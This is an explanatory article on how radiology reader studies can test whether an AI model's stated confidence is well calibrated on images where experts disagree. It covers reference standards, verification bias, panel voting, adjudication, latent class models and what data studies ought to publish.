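# Testing AI Confidence on Ambiguous Images with Radiology Reader Studies

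## What a reader study is and what makes an image ambiguous

A reader study is an experiment that measures how well people or computer models judge a fixed set of images under controlled conditions. Radiologists have run such studies since soon after the Second World War, at first to compare imaging techniques and more recently to test software that helps doctors read images. The same method can test an artificial intelligence (AI) model that gives a confidence level with its answers, including answers about images on which experts disagree.

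Suppose five radiologists independently read the same chest radiograph. Three report a lung opacity, a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should, and two report none. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, reports an opacity with 95% confidence. The radiologists' vote can't show whether that confidence is right, because the majority could be mistaken. A further test on this patient can't show it either, because a model whose 95% confidence is accurate will still be wrong about one time in twenty.

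Films that divide radiologists are common. CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs from Stanford, has an evaluation set of 500 films, each labelled by five radiologists. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five split three to two over lung opacity on 106 of the films, and over cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on 142. Evaluations usually take the majority answer as the truth, so a three-to-two film counts the same as a unanimous one.

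### The basic terms

A reader is anyone who interprets the images, which here means each radiologist and the model. A case is the unit a reader judges, which can be one patient, one image (such as the chest film above) or a set of images. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. The paper defines a reader study as one in which readers interpret images for a specified clinical task and give an objective answer, such as a rating of how likely a condition is. A survey that asks doctors whether they like a piece of software does not qualify.

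To score those answers, the investigator needs a reference standard, which is the procedure that supplies the answers to compare them with, such as a biopsy or the majority vote of five radiologists. Many authors call this "ground truth" instead. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) follows reporting guidance that prefers "reference standard" wherever the labels themselves are uncertain. That term is a useful reminder that the standard may be wrong or reflect disagreement.

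Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that the reader calls positive. In the reader study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, sensitivity was the share of pathology-confirmed cancers for which the reader recommended recalling the patient. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that the reader calls negative, so a reader who clears 80 of 100 healthy patients has a specificity of 80%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the finding. Investigators often raise it to save reading time. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists read 500 cases, half of them malignant, a far higher prevalence than in any screening clinic.

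How confident an observer should be in a "present" answer depends a good deal on prevalence, the proportion of cases that are diseased. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, gives the example of an observer with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity who judges 1,000 cases. If 500 are positive, the observer produces 475 true positives and 100 false positives, so a "present" answer is right 83% of the time. If only 250 are positive, there are 238 true positives and 150 false positives, and a "present" answer is right 61% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same if only the proportion of diseased cases changes. But a model that had learned to give its positive answers 83% confidence in the first set would be badly overconfident in the second.

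A confidence rating is a reader's graded statement of how sure they are, either that the finding is present or that their own answer is right. These two ratings differ when the answer is negative. For example, a model that answers "no opacity" with 95% confidence in that answer assigns a 5% probability to an opacity being present.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the standard example that a model should be correct on about 70% of the cases to which it assigns a class with 70% confidence. Classic reader studies don't need calibration. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) advises investigators to tell readers that their scores are not probabilities, because the scores are meant to rank the cases from least to most suspicious. A radiologist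 who scores every case ten points too high produces the same ranking. To test a model that reports 95% confidence, a reader study must also check whether the model is correct on about 95% of such cases, which studies of radiologists mostly had no need to do.

### From radar to radiology

Reader studies are based on signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the early 1950s while studying how radar operators pick out aircraft and missiles on a noisy screen. The theory separately measures how well an observer can tell signal from noise and how readily the observer reports a signal. A plain count of errors combines the two, so two equally skilled radiologists may have very different error counts because one of them reports every faint shadow. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold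 for reporting changes, showing the trade-off between them.

Radiology already had a problem that this theory could address. Krupinski recounts that investigators after the war wanted to know which of four X-ray techniques was best for tuberculosis screening, but radiologists disagreed so much with one another and with their own earlier readings that the investigators could not rank the techniques. Until then, people had presumed that all radiologists see the same thing in the same film. Lee Lusted brought ROC analysis into medicine in the 1960s, and it became the usual tool for comparing readers. It works best on doubtful images. *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task* repeats a condition set by Charles Metz, one of the method's main developers, that the decisions in such a study should be of borderline difficulty, because the investigator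 learns little from graded ratings when the answer is obvious.

The tuberculosis studies also show why one reader is not enough. If a single radiologist does better with technique A, the technique may be better or the radiologist may just be more used to it. A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study has several readers judge many cases. Its analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations, because other radiologists or other patients would have produced a somewhat different result. Gallas lists the sources of variation as the difficulty of the cases, the skill of the readers and the interaction of the two, for example when training or experience makes one reader good at cases that the others find hard. An MRMC analysis widens the margin of error to allow for all of these. Its result then applies to readers and patients outside the study, but Petrick and colleagues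 point out that this is true only if those in the study were representative.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

Radiologists can disagree about an image for different reasons. Sometimes the question has a factual answer that a later test can reveal. For example, a biopsy can check whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer by sampling the tissue. The mammography study *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance* counted a case as positive if a biopsy confirmed a malignant lesion within two years of the screening, and as negative if no biopsy did so or if follow-up mammograms stayed normal over the same period. The seven radiologists in that study may well have been unsure about something that other people later found out. The positive labels are more reliable than the negative ones, because a cancer that grew too slowly to be noticed within two years would count as negative.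 Pathologists also disagree with one another, so a biopsy reduces the doubt but doesn't always remove it.

In other cases the fact exists, but nobody will learn it. Krupinski describes lung nodules under 5 mm on a CT scan, which images the body in slices. A biopsy of such a small nodule is difficult, may puncture the lung and is unlikely to yield enough tissue, so the radiologist may recommend another scan in six months instead. If the patient never comes back, the record will not show whether the nodule was cancer. Old archives have the same gap on a large scale. The CheXpert films date from 2002 to 2017, and an investigator today cannot send those patients for a CT scan. Where no definitive test exists, studies commonly use a panel of experts instead. The panel's answer is evidence about the fact and may be wrong. Some studies bring in an extra expert to break a tie. Elangovan and colleagues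 count that expert's answer as one more opinion, because a different expert might have broken the tie the other way.

A third source of disagreement is the category itself. Gitau writes about classifying plasma cells in bone marrow, which doctors count to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The World Health Organization's criteria require that at least 10% of the marrow's cells be plasma cells of a single clone. But plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists classify borderline cells differently. In Gitau's view, when two haematologists disagree, neither is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a shared standard that nobody has fully written down. Suppose a smear of 500 cells has 48 clear plasma cells and 6 borderline ones. Even with a sharper microscope, a strict reader could exclude the borderline cells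 and get 9.6%, below the diagnostic threshold, while a lenient reader could include them and get 10.8%, above it.

The vote count alone is not enough to tell which of these situations produced it, though some work on AI uncertainty assumes that it is. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as a direct reflection of irreducible ambiguity, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) take much the same view in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, and one of their examples is a skin lesion that some dermatologists call malignant and others benign. A biopsy would settle most such cases, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for someone who has only the photograph. Even then, a model might extract more from the photograph than the dermatologists do. Such a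 model could properly be more confident than the panel about the biopsy result, but not about where a disputed boundary lies, because there is no further fact to be confident about. Unanimity does not prove that an image is clear either, since five radiologists can all miss the same tumour.

### Four targets for one number

A confidence of 95% is a forecast, so it has to be about something. For the opening film, it could be about any of four things: the fact established by a later test, the panel's majority answer, the answer a future qualified reader would give, or the whole spread of expert answers.

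To see how far these differ, imagine 100 films like the opening one. On each, three of five panel radiologists report an opacity, and the model reports one at 95% confidence. Suppose same-day CT scans confirm the opacity in 95 of the patients, and on every film 60% of all qualified radiologists would report it.

| What the 95% should track | What happens on the 100 films | How the 95% fares |
|---|---|---|
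| The later-verified fact | CT confirms the opacity on 95 | Right |
| The panel's majority answer | The majority reports an opacity on all 100 | 5 points too low |
| The answer of a future qualified reader | The next radiologist reports an opacity on about 60 | 35 points too high |
| The spread of expert answers | Experts divide 60 to 40 on each film, the model 95 to 5 | 35 points off on every film |

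The CT result here is invented, but the 60% is realistic. Elangovan and colleagues also had answers from three radiologists outside the CheXpert panel. These three matched the panel's majority 62% of the time on average when the panel split three to two over lung opacity, compared with 96% when it was unanimous.

Most evaluations use the majority answer, which is easy to obtain and gives every case one label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows the weakness of this approach in an experiment on text, using pairs of sentences for which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The researchers built an artificial predictor that reproduced the exact vote shares on every pair. It always picked the majority answer, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only about 75%. The standard measure of calibration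 error counted the difference as an error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary language model. The predictor was therefore rated as worse calibrated than the language model, even though it matched human opinion exactly and the language model did not. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar problem with medical data, where forcing a single label favours models that fit the label over models that express realistic doubt.

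This objection is strongest where the category boundary is in dispute. If the panel is instead used to estimate a hidden fact, and its members err independently and are right more often than not, the majority is a better guide than any one member, and a model may reasonably be more confident than the vote share. But a majority of five is still unreliable. If 60% of radiologists would report the opacity, a majority of a new panel of five would report it only about 68% of the time.

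Olayinka formally defines the future-reader target as the probability that the AI system's answer on a case matches that of a new reader, drawn from the same qualified population and working under a stated reading condition. Olayinka strictly separates this agreement from biological truth. The study compared one system's fixed yes-or-no decisions on 1,144 locations in breast-cancer slides with those of five readers, who worked once without suggestions from a separate algorithm and once with them. Raw agreement was about 55% both times, but a fifth of the individual reader-and-location pairs switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the system. Estimates of agreement with a future reader ranged from roughly 41% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions. Anyone who chooses this target therefore has to state who counts as a qualified reader and what that reader sees. Five readers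 are also a small sample from which to infer a population.

Matching the spread of expert answers is a stricter requirement than calibration to a future reader's answer. Let f(x) be the model's probability of an opacity on image x, and π(x) the share of qualified readers who would report one. Calibration to a future reader requires only that, among all images to which the model gives probability p, readers report an opacity a fraction p of the time. Matching the spread requires f(x) = π(x) on every image. Suppose 90% of radiologists would report an opacity on half the images in a set and 30% would on the other half. A model that always answers 60% is perfectly calibrated to the next reader but differs from the share of readers reporting an opacity by 30 percentage points on every image.

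Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found that common explanations of calibration blur this difference, because the "event" that should occur 70% of the time may be either the model being right or a person choosing that label. If a model divides its probability evenly among the possible answers, a user cannot tell whether all of them are plausible or the model has failed to rule out the wrong ones. Similarly, in the terms of *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), a 60% vote share for one answer means a 60% chance that it is correct only if the votes are calibrated, so that the leading answer is correct on 60% of all questions with that split. On the 100 imagined films, the leading answer was correct 95% of the time.

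### Choosing the target before collecting data

An investigator has to choose one of these targets before any reader sees a case, partly because the choice can reverse the result, so an investigator who chose afterwards could report the same method as a success or a failure. Tao and colleagues built a small artificial data set in which one cluster of points was ambiguous, with 70% of annotators choosing one label and 30% another. They then applied a standard correction that rescales a model's confidence to fit the majority labels. Average calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the label of a randomly drawn annotator.

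The data a study needs also depends on the target. If the target is a fact verified later, the investigator needs cases with a biopsy or adequate follow-up. This rules out many archives, and there is no such fact to measure when experts disagree about where the category boundary lies. If the target is the majority answer, the study needs a panel and a rule for combining its votes. Predicting a future reader's answer requires readers who represent the intended population and work under the conditions the claim is about. Measuring the spread of answers requires many independent answers per case. With only five votes, the estimate of a true 60% share has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The investigator must record each of these answers separately before the panel discusses the case, because nobody can recover the original division from an agreed label.

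## Building a reference standard when experts disagree

If the model's confidence should track a fact about the patient, pathology or follow-up is the strongest source for the reference standard. Without either, the investigator can, in order of preference, take independent votes from a panel, have the panel settle its disagreements (adjudication), or use a statistical model to estimate the truth from the votes. Independent votes come first among these because a test of confidence needs a record of how divided the experts were. An investigator who only wanted one good label per case might well prefer adjudication to a simple vote.

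### Pathology and follow-up

After a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope, and the investigator labels the image with the diagnosis. Follow-up means waiting to see whether disease appears. Both are expensive. A biopsy also carries some risk for the patient, and follow-up can take years, during which some patients drop out.

Pathologists are readers too, and they often disagree about early disease. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025) compared pathologists' diagnoses of 792 moles and melanomas. All of them agreed on 424 cases (54%), and at least five agreed on 720 (91%). They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas, the earliest kind. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* cites a smaller study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals, where Cohen's kappa was about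 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One pathologist's report is a weak standard for lesions like these, and the 2025 study suggests using at least two pathologists.

A more serious problem is verification bias, which arises when the decision to biopsy depends on the reading that the study is meant to test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A radiologist flags 80 of them as suspicious, along with 90 of the 900 patients without cancer, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors biopsy all 170 flagged patients but only 83 of the other 830, and those 83 include 2 of the 20 patients whose cancer the radiologist missed. An investigator who counts only the 253 biopsied patients will calculate a sensitivity of 98% (80 of 82) and a specificity of 47% (81 of 171).

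Verification bias also distorts tests of confidence. A model that gave each of the 1,000 patients a 10% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated. But 32% of the biopsied patients have cancer, so if the model were tested only on them, it would appear to understate the risk by a factor of three.

If the investigator knows how often doctors biopsied each group, the usual correction is to weight the patients. Each unsuspicious patient with a biopsy counts ten times, which restores the 20 missed cancers and the 810 healthy patients. The weights will be wrong if doctors chose those patients for a lump or a family history rather than more or less at random. Another approach is to follow up everyone who had no biopsy, as the mammography study with a two-year follow-up did. This supplies the missing labels, but the positive and negative labels then come from different tests.

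Someone also has to interpret the follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of fainting, used a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist from outside the study group to do this. They reviewed a patient only if the diagnoses from the treating physician, the research physician and the one-year follow-up did not all match. When all three matched, the original diagnosis counted as correct. This saved the experts work, but it made the treating physician's diagnosis part of the standard used to judge it, a problem called incorporation bias. If later doctors accepted a mistake in the notes, the study would count the mistake as correct. An AI study would have the same problem if the doctors who settled the final diagnosis had seen the model's answer.

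### Independent votes

In a panel vote, several qualified readers each judge every case without seeing one another's answers or the model's. The investigator records each answer and calculates the vote share. The main drawback is reading time, since five readers and 500 films make 2,500 readings. But a panel can label old archives such as CheXpert.

When readers make errors independently, a panel's majority vote is much more accurate than its members. Suppose three readers each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. On a diseased patient, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority vote therefore has a sensitivity of about 0.90 and, by the same arithmetic, a specificity of about 0.97.

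Majority votes typically err by overruling a correct minority. If one reader notices a faint fracture and two overlook it, the image is labeled as having no fracture.

Majority voting can also inflate the scores of the panel's own members, because each member's vote counts toward the majority. If three readers each flip a coin on every film, each will match the majority 75% of the time, while an outsider who flips a coin will match it 50% of the time. Scoring a model and a panel member against the full panel would therefore be unfair to the model. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) instead used a leave-one-out comparison, which removes the dermatologist being compared from the reference standard.

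### Adjudication

In adjudication, either another expert decides the disputed cases or the panel discusses them until it agrees. Discussion can correct oversights that a vote would not. Suppose one of three eye specialists spots a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel of the retina, and the other two miss it. The first specialist would lose a vote, but in a discussion can point to the spot and ask the others to look again.

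A team at Google studied this approach in diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause vision loss. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) attribute much of the variation between graders to the fine features they have to detect, such as microaneurysms and small haemorrhages. For the 2018 journal version, an algorithm, US board-certified ophthalmologists and retinal specialists graded images from screening programmes. The retinal specialists then adjudicated their grades to reach a consensus. The team used this consensus to measure the errors of individual graders and of majority votes, and to train a better algorithm.

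Review Education Group's *Clinical Acumen Boosts AI Accuracy* reports that the algorithm's AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 for a random one. The improvement required only a small set of adjudicated cases, but the new version also used higher-resolution images, so the labels don't account for all of it. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the specialists' own conventions. The algorithm is now of historical interest, but the argument for adjudication still applies wherever readers overlook small findings.

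Adjudication takes up the time of scarce specialists, often over several rounds. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an online tool meant to make it easier. Two panels that used the tool agreed closely with a baseline procedure, with weighted kappas of 0.948 and 0.943. Two more panels, which also had a rubric of features to check, scored 0.921 and 0.963 and needed fewer rounds to reach consensus. These figures show that different panels can repeat the procedure and get much the same grades. They are weaker evidence that the grades are correct, because panels with the same training might make the same mistakes.

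Group discussion typically goes wrong when readers defer to senior members. A junior radiologist who saw a nodule may drop the point when the head of department sees nothing. Suppose two of the three readers in the earlier calculation always defer to the third. The panel's sensitivity is then 80%, the same as one reader's, instead of the 90% expected from three independent votes. The record would show a unanimous panel, so anyone who later used it to test a model's confidence would mistake these cases for clear ones.

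Besides recording its votes before the discussion, the panel can exchange anonymous written comments or have its most junior member speak first. It should also be free to leave a case unresolved, because if it must agree on a borderline image, the label may only reflect who gave in first.

### Estimating the truth from the votes

A statistical model can estimate the probability of disease from the readers' votes. The calculation is easy if the investigator knows how accurate the readers are. Suppose the prevalence is 0.2 and three independent readers each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Two report disease and one does not.

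If the patient has the disease, two readers were right and one missed it. The probability of having the disease and getting these votes is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0256. If the patient is healthy, two readers raised a false alarm and one was right, and the corresponding probability is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0072. The probability of disease given these votes is therefore 0.0256 / (0.0256 + 0.0072), or about 0.78, but majority voting records the case as a certain positive.

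| Votes for disease | Vote share | Majority label | Probability of disease | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | Disease | 99% | 103 |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | Disease | 78% | 98 |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | No disease | 9% | 214 |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | No disease | 0.3% | 585 |

A model that gave cases with two positive votes out of three a 78% chance of disease would be exactly right, but it would look underconfident against the majority labels, which mark all of these cases as diseased. The vote share is also a poor estimate of the probability. One positive vote out of three is a 33% share but only a 9% chance of disease, because these readers flag some healthy patients and most patients are healthy. If only 2% of patients had the disease, two positive votes out of three would mean a 22% chance of disease, and the majority label would be wrong in most such cases.

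In practice nobody knows the readers' true sensitivity and specificity, because measuring them would require the missing reference standard. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the readers' error rates and the truth together. For a yes-or-no finding, it works as follows:

1. Give each case a provisional probability of disease equal to its vote share.
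2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. A case with a probability of 0.67 counts as two-thirds of a diseased patient and one-third of a healthy one.
3. Use the new estimates to recalculate the probability for each case, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

On the 1,000 cases in the table, the first pass gives a prevalence of 0.24, a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.91. Further passes bring these estimates to the true values of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90. A reader who often disagrees with the others gets a poor estimated accuracy and has less influence on the result. When there are more than two possible answers, the method estimates how often each reader gives each answer for each true category.

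The pattern of agreement among readers' votes can by itself reveal how accurate each reader is. Three readers can produce eight combinations of votes, and because the eight frequencies must add up to 100%, they supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. Two readers supply only three numbers for five unknowns, so the method can't work without further assumptions. Even with three readers, a mirror-image solution in which every reader is wrong more often than right fits equally well. The investigator has to rule it out by assuming that the readers are better than chance.

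Dawid and Skene's method is a latent class model, which explains the observed votes by a hidden category, such as diseased or healthy. More elaborate versions allow for cases of different difficulty or for readers whose errors are related. The NuCLS pathology data set used a procedure of this kind to infer labels from several pathologists. Once the votes are collected, the analysis takes almost no extra work, but it needs a good number of diseased cases to estimate sensitivity well. The basic method also assumes that readers' errors are independent given the patient's true state.

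### When readers make the same mistake

The assumption that readers make errors independently is often false. Suppose that in the same two-to-one vote, the two readers who reported disease trained under the same teacher and always give the same answer, so their votes count as one. The probability that the patient has the disease and the readers vote this way is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. The probability that the patient is healthy and the readers vote this way is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072. The chance of disease given these votes is therefore about 31%, compared with 78% under the standard calculation.

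Readers can also share an error because of the image itself. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer, but 50 of the tumours are invisible on the film. Each reader flags 90% of the visible tumours and 10% of all other films, including those with hidden tumours, so a reader's true sensitivity is 70%. Dawid and Skene's method will estimate sensitivity at 90% and prevalence at 15% instead of 20%, because the votes on hidden tumours look just like the votes on healthy patients. The method finds the patients who look ill to these readers, and its model fits the votes perfectly, so an investigator could not tell from the votes that it had missed the patients with hidden tumours.

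The problem gets worse if the AI model misses the same cancers as the readers. A model trained on radiologists' reports would probably miss the cancers on those 50 films too. If it answered "no cancer" with 99% confidence on all 850 films without a visible tumour, its confidence would look about right against the estimated standard, but it would be correct on only 94% of the films.

Unrelated errors have the opposite effect. If the panel wrongly reports disease and the model correctly reports none, the model's correct answer is scored as an error. Olayinka notes that when a test and an imperfect reference standard make related errors, the test's apparent performance can be biased in either direction, and that latent class models can overstate accuracy when their assumptions fail. An investigator who has only the panel's votes therefore cannot assume that an imperfect standard understates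 the model's accuracy.

Adding more readers of the same kind won't correct the errors they share. The money is better spent on verifying some cases with a stronger test, such as a CT scan, including films that the whole panel called clear, since any abnormality that every reader missed will be among those. If this is impossible, the investigator can at least recruit readers with different training and recalculate the result under several assumptions about how closely the readers' errors are correlated.

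### An uncertain standard in dermatology

*Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to account for this uncertainty when evaluating an AI system. In its data set, dermatologists diagnosed each case from three photographs taken with consumer cameras. Each dermatologist could list several of 419 possible conditions and rank them, with ties allowed.

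The established way to turn these lists into a single label gives a dermatologist's first choice 1 point, the second choice half a point, the third a third of a point and so on, with tied conditions splitting the points. The condition with the highest total becomes the label. This can hide a lot of disagreement. For one patient in the paper, five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma, and four listed haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels that the paper classes as medium risk. But haemangioma tended to rank higher, so it gets 33% of the points and melanoma 27%. The label is therefore haemangioma, and an evaluation would mark down a model that answered melanoma.

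Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with many plausible ones. They treated the points as evidence about an underlying set of probabilities, drew 1,000 versions of those probabilities at random, and scored the AI system against the most probable condition in each version. For the patient above, that condition was haemangioma in some versions and melanoma in others. One example model's suggestions included the most probable condition in about 70% of the versions. A second model suggested both conditions, so it included the most probable one in every version.

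A setting for how much to trust the dermatologists controls how widely the draws vary. Complete trust gives the single label again. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each reader's accuracy from the votes, but Stutz and colleagues left trust adjustable and reported results across a range of values. They did this for two ways of combining the lists, which broadly agreed on which cases were uncertain (a correlation of 0.9) but could differ substantially on individual cases.

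At a medium level of trust, the leading diagnosis was clearly unstable for at least a quarter of the cases. The team tested four classifiers. The share of cases in which the leading diagnosis was among a classifier's top three varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws, although the classifier and the photographs stayed the same. Classifiers typically scored higher against the single labels than on average over the draws. When the researchers required a classifier to match the top two or three conditions as a set, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the classifiers changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk helped somewhat, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level.

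Two US dermatologists also reviewed some of the most disputed cases with the team. They blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a few cases on mistakes by the original dermatologists. The exercise was small and informal, but it helps explain when adjudication is worthwhile. Discussion can correct an oversight such as a missed microaneurysm, but if the photograph doesn't contain the answer, it will mostly produce an agreed guess.

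The method can miss shared errors because it assumes that the dermatologists judge independently once the underlying probabilities are known. If they all misread the same kind of lesion, the draws will agree with one another and the case will look certain.

The choice of labels also affects systems that state their uncertainty. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied a method that lists several possible diagnoses and aims to include the right one a fixed fraction of the time. They tuned it on voted labels to succeed 72% of the time. It appeared to meet this target only because voting had removed the experts' doubt from the labels. Measured against the experts' own annotations, it fell short by 10% on average.

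### Changing the panel

When a panel of readers sets the reference standard, the same model can get a different score with a different panel. Suppose a model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and 20% of patients have the disease. The first panel has three readers, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The second has three readers who call disease more readily, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If all errors are independent and each panel decides by majority vote, the model's measured sensitivity is 81% with the first panel and 66% with the second. Out of every 1,000 patients, the first panel labels 22 healthy patients as diseased, and the second labels 83. The model correctly calls most of these patients healthy, but the study counts each of those correct answers as a missed case.

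Recent work suggests that this happens in real evaluations. Olayinka cites a 2026 study of pathologists who used AI to score HER2, a protein that helps doctors choose treatment for breast cancer, which reported that the AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. The melanoma study suggests how large the effect could be. Its expert panel disagreed with the local pathologists in 14.9% of cases and with the dermatologists in 33.5%. A model that reproduced the local pathologists' diagnoses perfectly would therefore score 100% against them and about 85% against the panel.

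An investigator can measure how much the choice of panel members affects the results without much extra work. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the tube between the ear and the throat, divided six experts into two panels of three. Most patients went to only one panel, which halved the work, but 20 went to both so that the researchers could check how well the panels agreed. The researchers also withheld most results of the tests under evaluation from the panels, to prevent incorporation bias. Sharing only 20 patients gives a rough estimate of agreement, but a study with a single panel can't estimate it. An investigator with one panel can still remove one member at a time and score the model again. A large change after removing one person is a sign that the result depends on that person's habits.

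### What to keep and publish

The most important data to keep are the individual votes, each with a code for the reader who gave it. For the 2026 skin-image benchmark, researchers started with 716 public cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, and kept the 318 that all three had marked as gradable. The format of the public labels meant they then had to reconstruct which dermatologist had given which diagnosis, and they got a valid result for only 78 cases. The label format therefore made the test harder, because those 78 cases had more diagnoses per case and lower average confidence among the dermatologists than the 240 the researchers had to drop.

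Individual votes are also useful for building models. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* trained one set of models on ordinary labels and fine-tuned a second set on the experts' votes. Combining the two improved the quality of the uncertainty estimates by 7% to 50% over the next-best method on four medical tasks. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* recommends that benchmark creators release the raw annotations, or at least the vote shares. Vote shares are enough to recalculate many scores, but not to fit Dawid and Skene's method or repeat the analysis without one reader.

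The record should also include each reader's specialty and years of experience, the instructions, and the information that came with the image. It should give a reason for any blank answer, because "saw nothing", "could not judge" and "did not read this case" mean different things. If the panel adjudicated, the investigator should keep the votes from before and after the discussion, the order in which members spoke or wrote, and the name or code of whoever made the final decision. Olayinka adds that a study should state whether an AI system influenced the labelling and, if so, whether the study then tested that same system.

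Published studies often leave such details out. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how researchers use and describe panels, recorded what was missing, and listed what to report. Two checklists for AI studies now cover many of these details. Under STARD-AI, which adapts the STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it if there were alternatives, and say whether the people who applied it knew the result of the test under study. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, also covers the source of the annotations, the annotators' qualifications, and how the authors measured and dealt with disagreement.

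Both are reporting checklists, so they set no minimum number of readers and don't forbid a weak reference standard. A study with a single annotator can comply by saying so. Studies with several annotators can also comply without releasing the individual votes, which other researchers would need to test the model's confidence against anything except the label the authors chose.

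## Choosing the cases, the readers and the reading plan

A random sample of patients contains few of the cases that a test of confidence needs. *Estimating screening mammography receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves* puts breast cancer at about five cases per 1,000 screening mammograms, and radiologists read at least 90% of such mammograms as negative or benign. A random 1,000 would therefore include about five cancers, and readers would spend most of their time on films that nobody disputes. Investigators usually address this through enrichment, deliberately including more cases of the kind they need than practice would supply.

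Investigators usually enrich a case set by adding cases with disease. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies whose software marks possible abnormalities on images, also allows a "stress test". In a stress test, investigators add cases that are harder than usual but that the software is still meant to handle. A study of confidence on ambiguous images is this kind of test.

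### Finding ambiguous cases

Investigators can find ambiguous cases by having a few readers review a large pool of images, then sorting the images by how much the readers agree. Suppose three radiologists read 2,000 films for lung opacity and are unanimous on 1,600 and divided on 400. The investigator draws 100 films at random from each group. CT scans show that the model was right on 95 of the unanimous films and 70 of the divided ones, so its raw accuracy is 82.5%. But divided films make up half of this sample and only a fifth of the pool. Weighting can correct for this, as it does for verification bias. Each unanimous film counts 16 times and each divided film 4 times, which gives a weighted accuracy of 90%.

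If the model had reported 90% confidence on every film, it would look overconfident in the raw sample and exactly right after weighting. But 90% is 20 points too high on the divided films, and the weighted total does not show this, so the study should also report each group separately. Enrichment does not reduce precision in this example. The weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of 200 films, which would include only about 40 divided ones.

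The investigator should use the first readers' votes only to sort the pool of films, then score the model against a new panel's readings of the films selected. Suppose 90% of radiologists would report an opacity on each of 900 films in the pool, and 60% would on each of another 100. Three readers will split two to one on about 315 films, about 243 of which will be fairly clear films on which one reader happened to disagree with the other two. Across the 315 films, 61% of the original votes report an opacity, but 83% of new readers' votes would. A model that matched the new readers would therefore look overconfident if it were scored against the original votes.

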